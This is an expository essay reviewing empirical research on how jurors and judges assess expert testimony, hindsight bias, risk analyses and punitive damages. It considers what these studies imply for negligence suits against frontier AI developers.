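Agreement of 75% or 80% is less impressive than it looks, because juries convict most defendants who go to trial and judges would convict even more. They would therefore often agree even if neither paid attention to the evidence. Spencer (2006), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts*, calculated that chance alone would produce 62% agreement in both Kalven and Zeisel's trials and those of 2000–01. The actual rates, leaving out hung juries, were 80% and 77% respectively.

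Spencer, a statistician, then worked out how accurate the juries could have been. If judge and jury are each right with probability *p* and make their mistakes independently, the probability that they agree, by both being right or both being wrong, is *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 77% when *p* is about 87%. A value of 13% fits equally well and is ruled out only by assuming that juries are usually right. The same calculation gives 89% for Kalven and Zeisel's trials.

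Even on these generous assumptions, about one verdict in eight was wrong in the newer trials. Spencer expected the true error rate to be higher. Judges are probably somewhat more accurate than juries, so the juries' own accuracy is probably lower than the shared figure. Judge and jury also hear the same witnesses, so they tend to make the same mistakes, which count as agreement. With further assumptions, he estimated that juries convicted about a quarter of the defendants who should have been acquitted and acquitted about one in seven of those who should have been convicted. These estimates are rough and apply only to the trials in the sample.

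Shared witnesses could have a much larger effect in a technical trial. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the expert testimony points to the truth in only 70% of trials, and that judge and jury each independently reach the conclusion it points to nine times out of ten. They will agree in 82% of trials (0.9² + 0.1²), but each will be right in only 66% (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). If the testimony always pointed to the truth, they would still agree in 82% of trials, but each would be right in 90%. A researcher who saw only the agreement rate could not tell these situations apart.

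### Malpractice verdicts and physicians' reviews

Avoiding this problem requires a measure that does not depend on the courtroom evidence. Medical malpractice comes closest to having one, because physicians outside the lawsuit can read the patient's records and rate the care. *Doctors & Juries* (2007), by the law professor Philip Peters, brought together seven studies from 1989 to 2006 that used such ratings. The plaintiffs' win rates reported in ABA Journal's *Opening Statements* imply that doctors won 80% to 90% of jury trials when the reviewers thought the evidence of negligence was weak, 70% to 80% when they thought it was unclear, and 50% when they thought it was strong.

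Verdicts therefore varied with the quality of the care, which is hard to reconcile with Brewer's view that a lay choice between experts is arbitrary. But juries were much better at rejecting weak claims than at upholding strong ones. When reviewers thought the patient should win, juries did no better than chance. Peters found that defendants and their hired experts were better than plaintiffs and theirs at winning verdicts that independent reviewers would reject. AI developers could have a similar advantage, since they employ many of the people who best understand their models.

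Jurors may also ask for more proof than civil law requires. Eisenberg and colleagues describe a 1971 survey in which judges put the civil standard at a 61% probability and jurors at 77%, almost the same as the 79% jurors gave for criminal cases. Only 25 jurors took part, and questionnaire answers may not match how jurors decide cases. Still, a jury that required 77% certainty would turn down many patients with good claims.

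The reviewers can also be wrong. In David Studdert and colleagues' 2006 study of 1,452 closed malpractice claims, one physician usually reviewed each file, for an average of 1.6 hours. Diamond and Salerno cite other research that found experts were more likely to call care negligent when the patient was badly hurt. In some verdicts that look like jury errors, the jury may have known more than the reviewer after hearing days of testimony.

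This kind of benchmark exists partly because medicine has settled customs. Courts traditionally let those customs define the care a doctor owed, although Peters (2002), in *The Role of the Jury in Modern Malpractice Law*, counted eleven states and the District of Columbia that had expressly abandoned the rule, and nine more that appeared to have done so. Where custom governs, reviewers and jurors both decide whether the doctor did what competent doctors do. In most other negligence cases, the jury may demand more care than the industry usually takes. Frontier AI development has few settled customs, so a panel of outside engineers reviewing a verdict against a developer would partly be judging how much risk is acceptable, and their disagreement with the jury would not show that the jury was wrong.

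### Cases that end before a verdict

The studies so far all describe disputes that went to trial, but few civil cases do. *Emergency Department and Urgent Care Medical Malpractice Claims 2001–15* (Wong, Parikh and colleagues, 2021) found that, of 6,779 claims, 66% were dropped or dismissed, 23% were settled, and only about 11% ended any other way.

The merits also seem to affect the outcome of claims that never reach a verdict. Mark Taragin and colleagues (1992) examined 8,231 closed claims against doctors insured by one New Jersey company. Patients received money in 21% of the claims where the insurer's physician reviewers thought the care defensible, 59% where this was unclear and 91% where they thought it indefensible. Of all the claims in Studdert's study, 73% ended as its reviewers thought they should. In 16%, an injured patient wrongly received nothing, and in 10%, the patient was paid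 although the doctor had made no mistake.

Peters (2007) explains in *The Fairness of Malpractice Settlements* that insurers and plaintiffs' lawyers both pay for independent evaluations and settle based on them. This may be why doctors do so well when strong cases against them reach a jury. Insurers have usually settled the cases they had no hope of winning, so the rest may include many where the insurer saw a defence that the reviewers missed. Settlement also makes the 79% agreement between judges and juries in civil trials somewhat more impressive, because the easiest cases, on which they would nearly always agree, have mostly settled.

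Malpractice insurers can sort claims this way because they have seen thousands of them. Nobody has yet seen that many claims over harm from frontier AI, so lawyers in the early suits have much less information for deciding which ones to settle. The cases that reach a jury may therefore be a different mix, and the win rates from malpractice trials may not apply to them.

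## Experiments on how jurors use expert testimony

Win rates alone can't show why jurors believed one expert rather than another, because the more eminent witness may also have had the stronger evidence or the better lawyer. Psychologists separate these influences with mock juries, people recruited to read or watch a trial and decide it. They write several versions of the same trial that differ in one respect, such as where the expert teaches, and randomly assign each participant to one. If one version produces more verdicts for the plaintiff than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to what they changed.

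Mock trials also make it easier than real trials to check whether jurors judged the evidence correctly. Researchers can have an expert rely on a sound study in one version of a case and a flawed study in another, then see whether jurors notice the flaw. If Brewer was right, jurors should miss it and judge the expert by credentials and manner instead.

### Two routes to persuasion

Many of these experiments rest on a theory from social psychology that people respond to an argument by either the central route, examining what the argument says, or the peripheral route, relying on cues such as the speaker's status. People take the central route only if they are both willing and able to follow the argument.

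*Complex Scientific Testimony* (Cooper, Bennett and Sukel, 1996) describes an earlier experiment on people's willingness to evaluate arguments. Participants heard a case for making university students sit a comprehensive final exam. Some thought it came from a prestigious commission on higher education, others from a high-school class. Participants sided with the prestigious source when the proposal would not affect them. When it would, they responded to the quality of the arguments, and the source made no difference.

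Jurors are presumably willing to think carefully about testimony because they know the verdict matters. Cooper and colleagues therefore expected the problem to be jurors' ability to understand it. If testimony is too technical to follow, even a conscientious juror has to rely on cues other than its content.

### Credentials, pay and likeability

In one experiment, 54 adults from the Princeton area watched a one-hour video of a trial. A worker claimed that PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had given him cancer. The company admitted exposing him to them, so the only question was whether the PCBs had caused his illness. One scientist testified for each side. In every version of the video, the company's expert was eminent and gave technical testimony.

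The worker's expert varied in credentials and language. He had either degrees from famous universities and 45 articles on cancer, or degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer publications. He testified either in plain language, about liver disease and damage to the immune system, or in technical language, about "hepatomegaly" and "lymphoid atrophy". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information.

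| The worker's expert | Jurors who found for the worker | Average estimate of the chance that PCBs caused his illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, modest credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, modest credentials | 83% | 70% |

The expert's credentials greatly affected how much jurors believed him when he spoke technically, but strong credentials did not reliably help him when he spoke plainly, and the apparent advantage of modest credentials in that case could be due to chance. The eminent expert convinced jurors more when he used jargon than when he made the same points clearly, so a lawyer with a famous witness would have little reason to ask for simpler language.

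The verdicts are weaker evidence than the estimates of probability. Each group had 12 to 16 people, so 91% and 64% correspond to about 11 jurors out of 12 and 10 out of 16. Cooper and colleagues report that this gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but for those counts, the Fisher's exact test they name gives about an 18% probability of a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ.

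Jurors respond to more than an expert's credentials. *Hired Gun Effect* (Cooper and Neuhaus, 2000) reports three further experiments that varied how much an expert earned from testifying and how often he did it. Jurors saw highly paid experts who testified frequently as "hired guns", and neither liked nor believed them. The effect was stronger when the testimony was complex. *Likeability and Expert Persuasion* found that people are also less persuaded by experts they dislike.

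Relying on credentials can be reasonable. Courts tell jurors to consider an expert's qualifications, and someone who cannot follow a dispute about cancer will probably do better by trusting the scientist who has published 45 articles on it than by guessing. Relying on credentials could not help in the PCB experiment, because both versions of the expert presented the same science. It also fails when the experts are equally eminent, and jurors must then use weaker cues or the evidence itself.

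### Whether jurors notice a flawed study

The psychologists Bradley McAuliff and Margaret Bull Kovera, with various colleagues, tested whether jurors can judge the evidence itself. McAuliff and Duckworth (2010), in *I Spy with My Little Eye*, describe a 2009 experiment built around a sexual harassment case. An expert for the plaintiff testified about how sexualised advertisements affect men's behaviour towards women. In the sound version of his study, he had randomly assigned men to see either sexualised or ordinary advertisements, and a woman who did not know which they had seen then interviewed them. Each of the other versions had one flaw:

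- **No control group.** All the men saw sexualised advertisements, so the expert had nobody to compare them with.
- **A confound.** One woman interviewed the men who had seen sexualised advertisements and a different woman interviewed the rest, so the interviewer might explain any difference.
- **Experimenter bias.** The interviewer knew which advertisements each man had seen, and might have treated him accordingly.

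Members of the public rated the sound study above the one with no control group, but not above the studies with the other two flaws. None of the flaws changed their verdicts.

McAuliff and Duckworth then gave 223 Californians a 16-page summary of a criminal trial in which a girl accused her stepfather of sexual abuse. A defence expert described his own research on whether questioning can distort children's memories. Again, jurors rated the study lower only when it lacked a control group. The researchers had expected jurors who missed the subtler flaws to rely on whether a journal had published the study, but publication instead raised ratings of the defendant's guilt when the study had no control group. This is odd because the expert was testifying for the defence.

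Jurors sometimes miss even the lack of a control group in a study. In a 2008 experiment by McAuliff and Kovera, only jurors who scored high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking hard, responded to this flaw. This fits with survey evidence about the public. *Juries Judging Science* (Hans, 2025) reports that 60% of American adults can identify the value of a control group. Judges who read similar flawed studies did no better than jurors.

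Both kinds of flaw could arise in a suit over AI. If an expert testified that many heavy users of a chatbot had become depressed, some jurors would probably ask how many similar people became depressed without using it. Jurors would be less likely to notice that a model had passed a safety test because its developer had trained it on the test questions, and someone would have to point that out to them.

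### Opposing experts and cross-examination

The Supreme Court assumed in *Daubert* that the other side would challenge weak expert testimony by cross-examining the expert and calling its own experts. Opposing experts are common. Cooper and colleagues cite a survey of 529 civil trials, 86% of which had expert testimony and 57% of which had opposing experts from the same general field.

An opposing expert could make jurors discount weak expert evidence but not strong evidence (sensitisation), as the Court hoped, or discount both (scepticism). To tell these effects apart, an experiment must have some jurors hear criticism of a sound study and others hear criticism of a flawed one.

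In a 2008 experiment by Lora Levett and Kovera, members of the public read a criminal case in which a defence expert relied on either a sound or a flawed study. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who either criticised the study's methods or simply gave opposing testimony. Hans reports that the opposing expert made jurors more sceptical of the defence expert even when the study was sound. Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution had an expert, whether or not that expert discussed methods. McAuliff and Duckworth note one sign that jurors learned from criticism of the methods. Those who read it rated the sound study somewhat higher than the flawed one, but the difference was only marginally significant.

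If scepticism leads jurors to discount the plaintiff's expert and the developer's expert equally, the plaintiff should lose, because she has the burden of proof. A developer could therefore benefit from calling an expert even if that expert's criticisms were poor. In Levett and Kovera's case, however, scepticism hurt the defendant, because jurors discounted his expert.

Newer experiments with forensic evidence suggest that the content of a rebuttal matters. Hans describes one by Gregory Mitchell and Brandon Garrett (2021), in which the prosecution relied on a fingerprint match. Jurors largely disregarded the match when a defence expert said that the print was too poor to judge, or that it ruled the defendant out. General testimony about error rates in fingerprint analysis had less effect. However, in a 2024 experiment by Garrett and two colleagues, a defence expert reduced the influence of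 a firearms examiner's evidence by explaining what research had shown about the limits of such examinations. These results show that rebuttal can weaken an expert's evidence, but they are not enough to show sensitisation, which would also require jurors to keep trusting good forensic evidence after hearing it criticised.

Cross-examination has a similarly mixed record. Hans cites a 1999 experiment in which it did not make students more sensitive to the quality of an expert's research. But Austin and Kovera (2015), in *Cross-examination educates jurors about missing control groups in scientific evidence*, found that it could help jurors notice a missing control group, the flaw they already find easiest to see. Kovera's overview of the field, *Making Science Clear in Court* (Association for Psychological Science), concludes that cross-examination and opposing experts help only sometimes.

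One obstacle is that the lawyer has to spot the flaw first. McAuliff and Duckworth describe a 2009 experiment in which lawyers read about an expert's planned testimony. The lawyers thought the expert's study was just as reliable without a control group as with one, and they were no more likely to ask the judge to exclude the testimony when the control group was missing. They trusted a study more if other scientists accepted it. AI developers, whose lawyers can consult the company's own engineers, would again have an advantage over injured users.

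The judge's screening may also make jurors less critical. In 2009 N. J. Schweitzer and Michael Saks found that people assumed a judge had checked an expert's evidence before the jury heard it, and rated weak evidence more highly when it was presented in a trial than when it was not. Admitting an opinion does not mean the judge found it correct, so jurors who treat admission as an endorsement give the opinion more credit than the judge did.

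### What changes when jurors talk

Most of these experiments stop before deliberation, so jurors never have to defend their opinions. In *Individual versus group decision making*, Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017) had juries deliberate to a verdict. They adapted the PCB case for 192 students in 32 juries of six, and gave the two scientists similar credentials and pay. One scientist relied on a published, peer-reviewed rat study with a control group and realistic doses. The other's study had none of these strengths. The researchers varied which side had the better study so that general sympathy for workers or companies could not explain the results.

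Every jury heard lawyers question both experts about their qualifications, their fees and how often they testified. Half the juries also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study. The students rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6, before and after deliberating.

| What jurors heard | When they gave ratings | Expert with the stronger study | Expert with the weaker study |
|---|---|---|---|
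| Flaws in the weaker study | Before discussion | 4.52 | 4.45 |
| Flaws in the weaker study | After discussion | 5.07 | 3.52 |
| Only questions about the experts themselves | Before discussion | 4.64 | 4.88 |
| Only questions about the experts themselves | After discussion | 4.76 | 4.36 |

Before deliberating, even jurors who had heard the flaws explained rated the two experts almost equally. Discussion raised their ratings of the stronger expert and lowered those of the weaker one, which is sensitisation rather than general scepticism. Experiments that ask jurors for their opinions right after the testimony may therefore underestimate the effect of cross-examination. Without the lawyer's criticisms, discussion helped much less, and jurors low in need for cognition seemed to become less accurate, although that result fell just short of statistical significance.

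The juries spent most of their time discussing the science. About 80% of their comments on the experts were about what the experts had said, and 14% were about cues such as their credentials and fees. Recordings of real civil juries in Arizona also show jurors engaging with the substance of expert testimony.

Surprisingly, juries that talked more about cues, such as an expert's fees, were more likely to choose the verdict that the better study supported. Salerno and colleagues found that this depended on who raised the cues. Jurors who already favoured the stronger expert were more persuasive to other jurors when they mentioned the other expert's fees as well as the science. The overall relationship between cues and accuracy only just reached statistical significance, so the finding needs repeating.

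Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth ran out of time at the 30-minute limit, so roughly a dozen must have agreed on the wrong verdict. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual verdicts, which on average favoured the stronger expert both before and after discussion. Real juries have much longer to deliberate, though Salerno and colleagues found no sign that juries that said more did better.

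Deliberation also improved understanding in an experiment with mock juries of local residents by Hans and colleagues (2011). The evidence was mitochondrial DNA from hairs in a suspect's sweatshirt. People share this DNA with their maternal relatives, so a match narrows the list of suspects without identifying one person. The researchers tested jurors before and after deliberation. Those with less formal education understood less at first and gained the most from deliberating, presumably because other jurors explained the evidence to them.

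### Numbers from experts

DNA experts often give a random match probability, the chance that a person picked at random would match the sample. Hans describes two common mistakes people make in interpreting it. If the probability is 1%, some people conclude that the defendant is 99% likely to be guilty, which is called the prosecutor's fallacy. Others decide that the evidence is worthless because many people would match.

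Suppose 10,001 people could have committed the crime and exactly one did. The culprit will match, and so will about 100 of the 10,000 innocent people, by chance. Without other evidence, a defendant who matches is one of about 101 such people, so the chance that he is guilty is about 1%, not 99%. Before the test it was about 0.01%, so the match has made his guilt roughly a hundred times more likely. Combined with other evidence against him, the match could be decisive.

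The way a probability is written also affects how people react to it. They find 0.001 more impressive than "1 in 1,000", although the two are equal. Hans suggests that people who see "1 in 1,000" concentrate on the 1 and neglect the 1,000. An expert on AI would also have to choose between these formats when reporting how often a model gives dangerous advice, and could influence jurors' reactions without saying anything false.

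### Better ratings without different verdicts

Jurors who recognise good research may still not use it. In *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026) asked people to imagine being jurors in several short criminal cases. In each, the defence lawyer cited research on false memories that cast doubt on the evidence. The researchers varied whether the research had about 10 participants or about 1,000, whether the scientists had preregistered it (published their plan in advance), and whether it was a first study, a replication or a meta-analysis (which combines the results of many studies). The final sample had 360 people, half of them with doctorates.

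People with and without doctorates both trusted larger studies more. In the part of the experiment on preregistration, people with doctorates rated their confidence in the findings at 43 out of 100 for small studies and 70 for large ones, while those without gave ratings of 53 and 68. Preregistration did not affect either group's confidence. Only people with doctorates trusted replications and meta-analyses more than first studies.

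None of this affected how guilty they thought the defendant was. Average guilt ratings stayed between 45 and 50 out of 100, and people who trusted the research more were no more likely to think the defendant innocent. McAuliff's 2009 experiment had produced the same gap between ratings and verdicts.

Jurors may have had good reason to give even an excellent study little weight in their verdicts, because research showing that suggestive questions can distort memory does not establish that they distorted a particular witness's memory. A jury in an AI case might likewise accept a rigorous study showing that chatbots sometimes worsen delusions and still doubt that a chatbot worsened the plaintiff's. But if jurors learn which evidence is better and don't use it to reach their verdicts, teaching them to judge research will not improve those verdicts much.

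### Opinions jurors bring to court

Jurors also interpret evidence in light of what they already believe. In a 1979 experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it did not. Each group found the study that supported its view more convincing, and the two groups disagreed more after reading both. Knowledge does not necessarily reduce this bias. In research on climate change, people who knew more about science were more biased in assessing the evidence.

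In the mitochondrial DNA experiment, jurors who worried about the dangers of science assessed the evidence less accurately, while enthusiasm for science made no difference. If worry about AI has the same effect, the jurors most alarmed by it may understand the technical testimony least. An AI company's lawyers might then try to keep such people off the jury, but the remaining jurors would not necessarily be more accurate, because those who think the danger is exaggerated may be just as selective about what they accept.

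### How far mock juries resemble real ones

Critics of mock juries object that the participants are often students. Salerno's participants were all students, with an average age of 19. But the PCB and control-group experiments used ordinary adults, and researchers who have compared students with broader samples have usually found little difference in decisions. In at least one comparison, students scored higher on need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy hard thinking. Experiments with students may therefore make jurors look better at judging science than they are.

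Real juries in long trials may be less educated than the participants in these experiments. Cooper and colleagues cite research by the Federal Judicial Center that found that jurors in long trials were less likely than those in short ones to have a college degree or specialised knowledge of the issues. Professionals get excused, and lawyers, who can reject some jurors, remove people who know the subject. In an AI trial, a lawyer could remove a software engineer who might have explained the testimony to the other jurors.

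Mock trials are also short, and nothing depends on the verdict. A real juror may hear an expert for days, see the other side challenge each point, and know that someone's money is at stake. These conditions should make jurors try harder, but under the two-route theory, effort helps only people who can follow the argument. Longer testimony might make a subject clearer or add more material that jurors cannot follow, and experiments with one-hour videos cannot show which happens.

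Mock trials are better at showing that credentials or criticism can influence jurors than at measuring how much they do so in court. The PCB experiment deliberately gave jurors a close case with a single issue. In a real trial, documents and other witnesses may matter more than either scientist. This is especially likely in negligence suits against AI developers, where jurors may learn more from a company's internal messages about a known fault than from any expert. None of the experiments described here included an AI expert as a witness, so we can only guess how jurors would weigh an AI expert's testimony against such messages.

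## Experiments on how jurors and judges judge risk, hindsight and damages

The worst harms people fear from frontier AI models are unlikely in any one year but would be enormous. Besides choosing between experts, jurors in a suit over such a harm would have to judge the risk when they already knew the harm had happened. They might also have to set damages in the billions. Psychologists, economists and lawyers have run experiments on how people judge unlikely but severe risks, how hindsight affects them, and how they set damages.

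### Judging a risk after the harm has happened

Jurors in a negligence case must judge the defendant by what it could have known before the injury. Hindsight bias, the tendency to see an event as more foreseeable after learning that it happened, makes this difficult. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested how much it changes verdicts. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording, with slides, about a city that had built a drawbridge. The city could employ an operator through the winter, for $100,000 a year, to raise the bridge if ice or loose boats threatened to dam the river. A flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring only if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

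Some students heard the evidence as members of a planning committee that had yet to decide, and the rest heard it as jurors. In the jurors' version, the city had not hired anyone, a barge and ice had jammed under the bridge, and a flooded bakery was suing. The same actors gave nearly identical testimony in both versions, and the judge told the jurors to consider only what the city knew when it decided.

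Six of the 25 committee members (24%) wanted to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned about half the jurors that "hindsight vision is always 20/20" and asked them to imagine other ways events could have gone. The warning made almost no difference, as 56% of these jurors found the city liable, compared with 58% of the others. Earlier experiments that did reduce hindsight bias required participants to state reasons for a different outcome, not just think about one.

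The gap is too large to be due to chance, but hindsight may not explain all of it, because a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning committee does not. Kamin and Rachlinski answered that the jurors also gave higher estimates of the chance of a flood. But students who reached the same decision gave similar estimates in both versions, about 16% and 18% if they favoured the operator and about 7% if they did not. Many may have decided first and then picked a number above or below 10% to match. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* separates hindsight bias from outcome bias, the assumption that people who cause accidents have been careless. A juror could estimate the odds correctly and still show outcome bias.

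The same doubt applies to Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi's larger claim, made in 1998, that hindsight makes juries bad at setting punitive damages, which are added to compensation to punish and deter. Richard Lempert disputed this in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) recounts that Lempert obtained Hastie and Viscusi's questionnaires and found that the two had told some participants to answer as ordinary citizens and others as jurors. The role alone changed people's answers substantially.

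Kamin and Rachlinski also allowed that the planners might be the ones in error, because people may underestimate the likelihood of events that have not yet happened. In their scenario, the river had reached dangerous heights in five of the previous 60 years but had never reached the level of the new bridge. An AI developer that reasons from the absence of past disasters could be making the same mistake, in which case a jury that found it negligent would be closer to the truth. Either way, precautions that most people think unnecessary beforehand may look obligatory after an accident, and developers will have trouble predicting which ones.

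### Punishing companies that weighed costs against lives

The economist Kip Viscusi has argued that a careful risk estimate, made in advance, could hurt a company in court, though a developer might expect it to help. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages against General Motors over burns to people in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed fire risks and the cost of design changes. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after a six-year-old boy was thrown from a minivan whose rear latch was allegedly defective. A stronger latch would have cost $100,000 for tooling and 50 cents a vehicle.

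Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested whether a company's risk analysis itself provokes jurors. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service a car-accident case, in versions that differed in whether the company had done a risk analysis and of what kind. Participants awarded punitive damages more often when it had done one, even a sound one. A company that put a higher value on each life, as government agencies do, received a larger penalty. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. In a related experiment described by Feigenson (2003), in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?*, 84% of participants wanted punitive damages over an aircraft defect that would have cost more to repair than its expected accidents would have cost.

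Viscusi also reports, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, that jurors made their largest errors in cases where the probability was low and the loss large. Catastrophic AI risks are of this kind. Suppose a developer publishes an estimate that its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping to cause an accident that kills 1,000 people, and says that a further safeguard would cost $50 million a year. The expected toll is 0.1 deaths a year. At $9.1 million a life, the figure American transport officials used in 2015, the safeguard would prevent about $910,000 of expected harm a year, far less than it costs. The usual legal test of reasonable care makes roughly this comparison. After the accident, a jury would see 1,000 deaths and a company that had declined to spend $50,000 to prevent each one. Jurors could also multiply the published $9.1 million by 1,000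 when setting damages.

A developer that had never made the estimate would have given the plaintiffs neither figure. This worries Viscusi, who wants companies to think systematically about safety. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) blames such verdicts for General Motors' later inattention to product safety, which became notorious through its faulty ignition switches. It proposes legal protection for companies' risk analyses. Another version of the argument, *Pricing lives for corporate and governmental risk decisions*, says only that the verdicts may be the cause, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

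The real cases are weaker evidence than the experiment. If four million vans had needed the new latch, fitting it would have cost Chrysler $2.1 million. With a life valued at $9.1 million, that was worth spending for a 25% chance of saving one person. The family's lawyers also accused Chrysler of weighing the repair against bad publicity and lost sales. *Pricing Lives* concedes that companies had set too low a value on lives. Juries may therefore have punished companies for bad analysis.

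There is also a case for punishing a company whose cost-benefit analysis was correct. Robert MacCoun's reply to Viscusi, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, called Viscusi's finding unsurprising after the outcry over Ford, which had used a cost-benefit analysis to reject an $11 safety change to each Pinto. Punitive damages usually require something like reckless disregard for life, and a written estimate of deaths proves that the company knew of the danger. Feigenson adds that Viscusi and his co-authors judged jurors only by whether their awards deterred efficiently, and neglected retribution, which is another purpose of punitive damages. Jurors who punish a company for knowingly trading lives for money may understand the analysis but apply a moral view that economists reject.

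Much would depend on how a developer's lawyers presented its analysis at trial. In a later experiment, reported in *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi found that awards varied with the presentation. His scenarios concerned analyses that companies made for their own use, and jurors might be kinder to a developer that had warned the public and let outsiders check its numbers. Making no estimate is also risky, since a plaintiff can argue that a careful developer would have made one.

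### How deliberation changes the size of awards

Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman (2000), in *Deliberating About Dollars*, recruited more than 3,000 jury-eligible citizens and formed over 500 mock juries of six. Each person watched a narrated summary of an injury case and chose either a punishment on a scale from 0 to 8 or a dollar amount of punitive damages. Each jury then had 30 minutes to agree.

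Discussion raised severe ratings on the rating scale and lowered mild ones, but it moved dollar awards only upwards. Of the juries that awarded anything, 83% chose more than their median member had wanted beforehand, and 27% chose at least as much as their most punitive member had wanted. Schkade and colleagues call this the severity shift, and suggest that arguing for more money is easier than arguing for less because a dollar scale has no upper limit.

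Averaging accounts for some of the shift. If six jurors favour $1 million, $1 million, $2 million, $2 million, $4 million and $20 million, the median is $2 million and the average is $5 million, so a jury that awards the average will seem to have become harsher. But averaging cannot explain the juries whose awards matched or exceeded the highest figure any member had favoured. Feigenson offers an explanation more flattering to jurors, that they heard good reasons for punishment that had not occurred to them, which is what deliberation is for. Testing this would require a record of what they said, which he did not have.

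The awards also varied enormously between juries that heard the same case. Feigenson gives the spread for two groups of cases:

| Cases | One jury in ten awarded at most | Median award | One jury in ten awarded at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five with the highest awards | $510,000 | $10 million | $29 million |
| The five in the middle | $140,000 | $800,000 | $11.2 million |

Discussion made this worse. The juries' awards were more scattered than the averages of six individual awards drawn at random.

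Jurors who have no scale of their own for damages rely on figures other people give them. In another experiment by members of the same group, about a toxic spill, awards rose with the sum the plaintiff's lawyer requested. An expert's damages model, such as the one Musk's side used against OpenAI, can have the same effect. In *The Challenge of Punitive Damages Mathematics*, Viscusi gave 353 people a formula that makes up for the injuries a company gets away with. Under this formula, a company that pays for only one injury in four should pay four times the harm when it is caught. Few people applied it correctly, and many instead used a figure that a lawyer or a news report had mentioned. Some may have been unwilling to apply the formula rather than unable. When members of the group surveyed law students at the University of Chicago, large majorities rejected a ruling based on the same theory.

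### The dispute over Exxon's funding

Sunstein, Hastie, Viscusi and two colleagues collected most of these experiments on punitive damages in *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (2002), and suggested replacing juries' punitive awards with a system of civil fines. Exxon had paid for much of the research, and cited it in its appeal against the $5.3 billion award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Feigenson and Vidmar both examined the experiments rather than dismiss them because of Exxon's involvement.

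Vidmar's main complaint was that the mock trials were nothing like real ones. In one sample case from the deliberation experiment, a child had swallowed medicine from a bottle with a faulty safety cap. The case was thirteen sentences long, and two of them gave the manufacturer's side. A group that has heard almost nothing but reasons to punish will naturally talk itself into punishing more. This is a serious objection to the severity shift, because a more balanced case might have produced no shift or a downward one. The objection does less to explain why juries that heard the same case chose such different sums.

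He pointed to an experiment by Stephan Landsman and colleagues that used a two-and-a-half-hour video with actors, arguments from lawyers on both sides and a judge's instructions. In its single-stage trials, a jury's expected award was lower than an individual's. Jury awards also varied less, but that is weaker evidence than it seems, because averages of six people's awards vary less than the individual awards do. Schkade and colleagues made the fair comparison, between jury awards and averages of randomly grouped individuals' awards.

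Vidmar also used evidence from real verdicts. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 punitive awards a year between 1989 and 1998. Across 270 awards from a slightly longer period, the median punitive award was 0.7 times the compensation. Of the twenty largest, six were against defendants who had no lawyer, and at least half ended in a reduced payment or none. These figures are evidence against the idea that American juries routinely ruin companies. They are less informative about a claim against a frontier developer, which would resemble the rare giant cases far more than the median one. The experiments suggest that nobody could forecast the award in such a case to within a factor of ten.

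### Whether judges do better

Viscusi found state judges less prone than jurors to mistaken beliefs about risk, and less inclined to think that any risk at all is unacceptable. Hastie and Viscusi claimed that judges were also less prone to hindsight bias, but Lempert's reanalysis did not support this. Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues studied actual trials in 45 large counties in 1996 and found no substantial difference between judges and juries in how often they awarded punitive damages or in the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages, although juries' awards ranged more widely.

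Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich tested judges directly. In a study they published in 2001 and summarised in *Judging by Heuristic* (2002), 167 federal magistrate judges, who handle much of the pre-trial work in federal courts, answered questions designed to provoke five common errors:

- anchoring;
- framing, in which people choose differently when the same options appear as gains or as losses;
- hindsight bias;
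- the inverse fallacy, which is the confusion behind the prosecutor's fallacy in DNA cases;
- egocentric bias, or overrating oneself.

"Inside the Judicial Mind" tested judges for five biases: anchoring, framing, hindsight bias, the inverse fallacy and egocentric bias. All five significantly affected the judges' answers. The judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than lay people to framing and the inverse fallacy, but not to the other three. Anchoring and hindsight bias matter most in a suit about a large, unlikely harm, and judges offer no clear advantage over lay people on either.

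Even absurd anchors influence people's estimates. Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie illustrate this by asking whether the average law review article has more or fewer than 11,432,839 words. Nobody believes the figure, but it still tends to raise people's guesses. Researchers disagree about the remedy. Vidmar cites experiments in which a low figure from the defence reduced mock jurors' awards. A post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, drawing on Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie's work with judges, argues that counter-anchors do not help because people fix on one number or the other. It suggests that guidelines like those for criminal sentences are more promising, but none exist for harm from frontier AI.

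In a bench trial, judges also have to disregard evidence they have seen and then excluded. When Landsman and Rakos (1994) gave judges and jurors a short product-liability case containing inadmissible evidence, the evidence swayed the judges as much as the jurors. *Implicit Bias in Judicial Decision Making* (Wistrich and Rachlinski 2017) uses inadmissible evidence as an example of how hard it is for judges to set aside an intuitive reaction. A frightening forecast about AI might still have some effect on a judge who excluded it and then decided on an injunction.

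### Doctors who followed or overruled an AI

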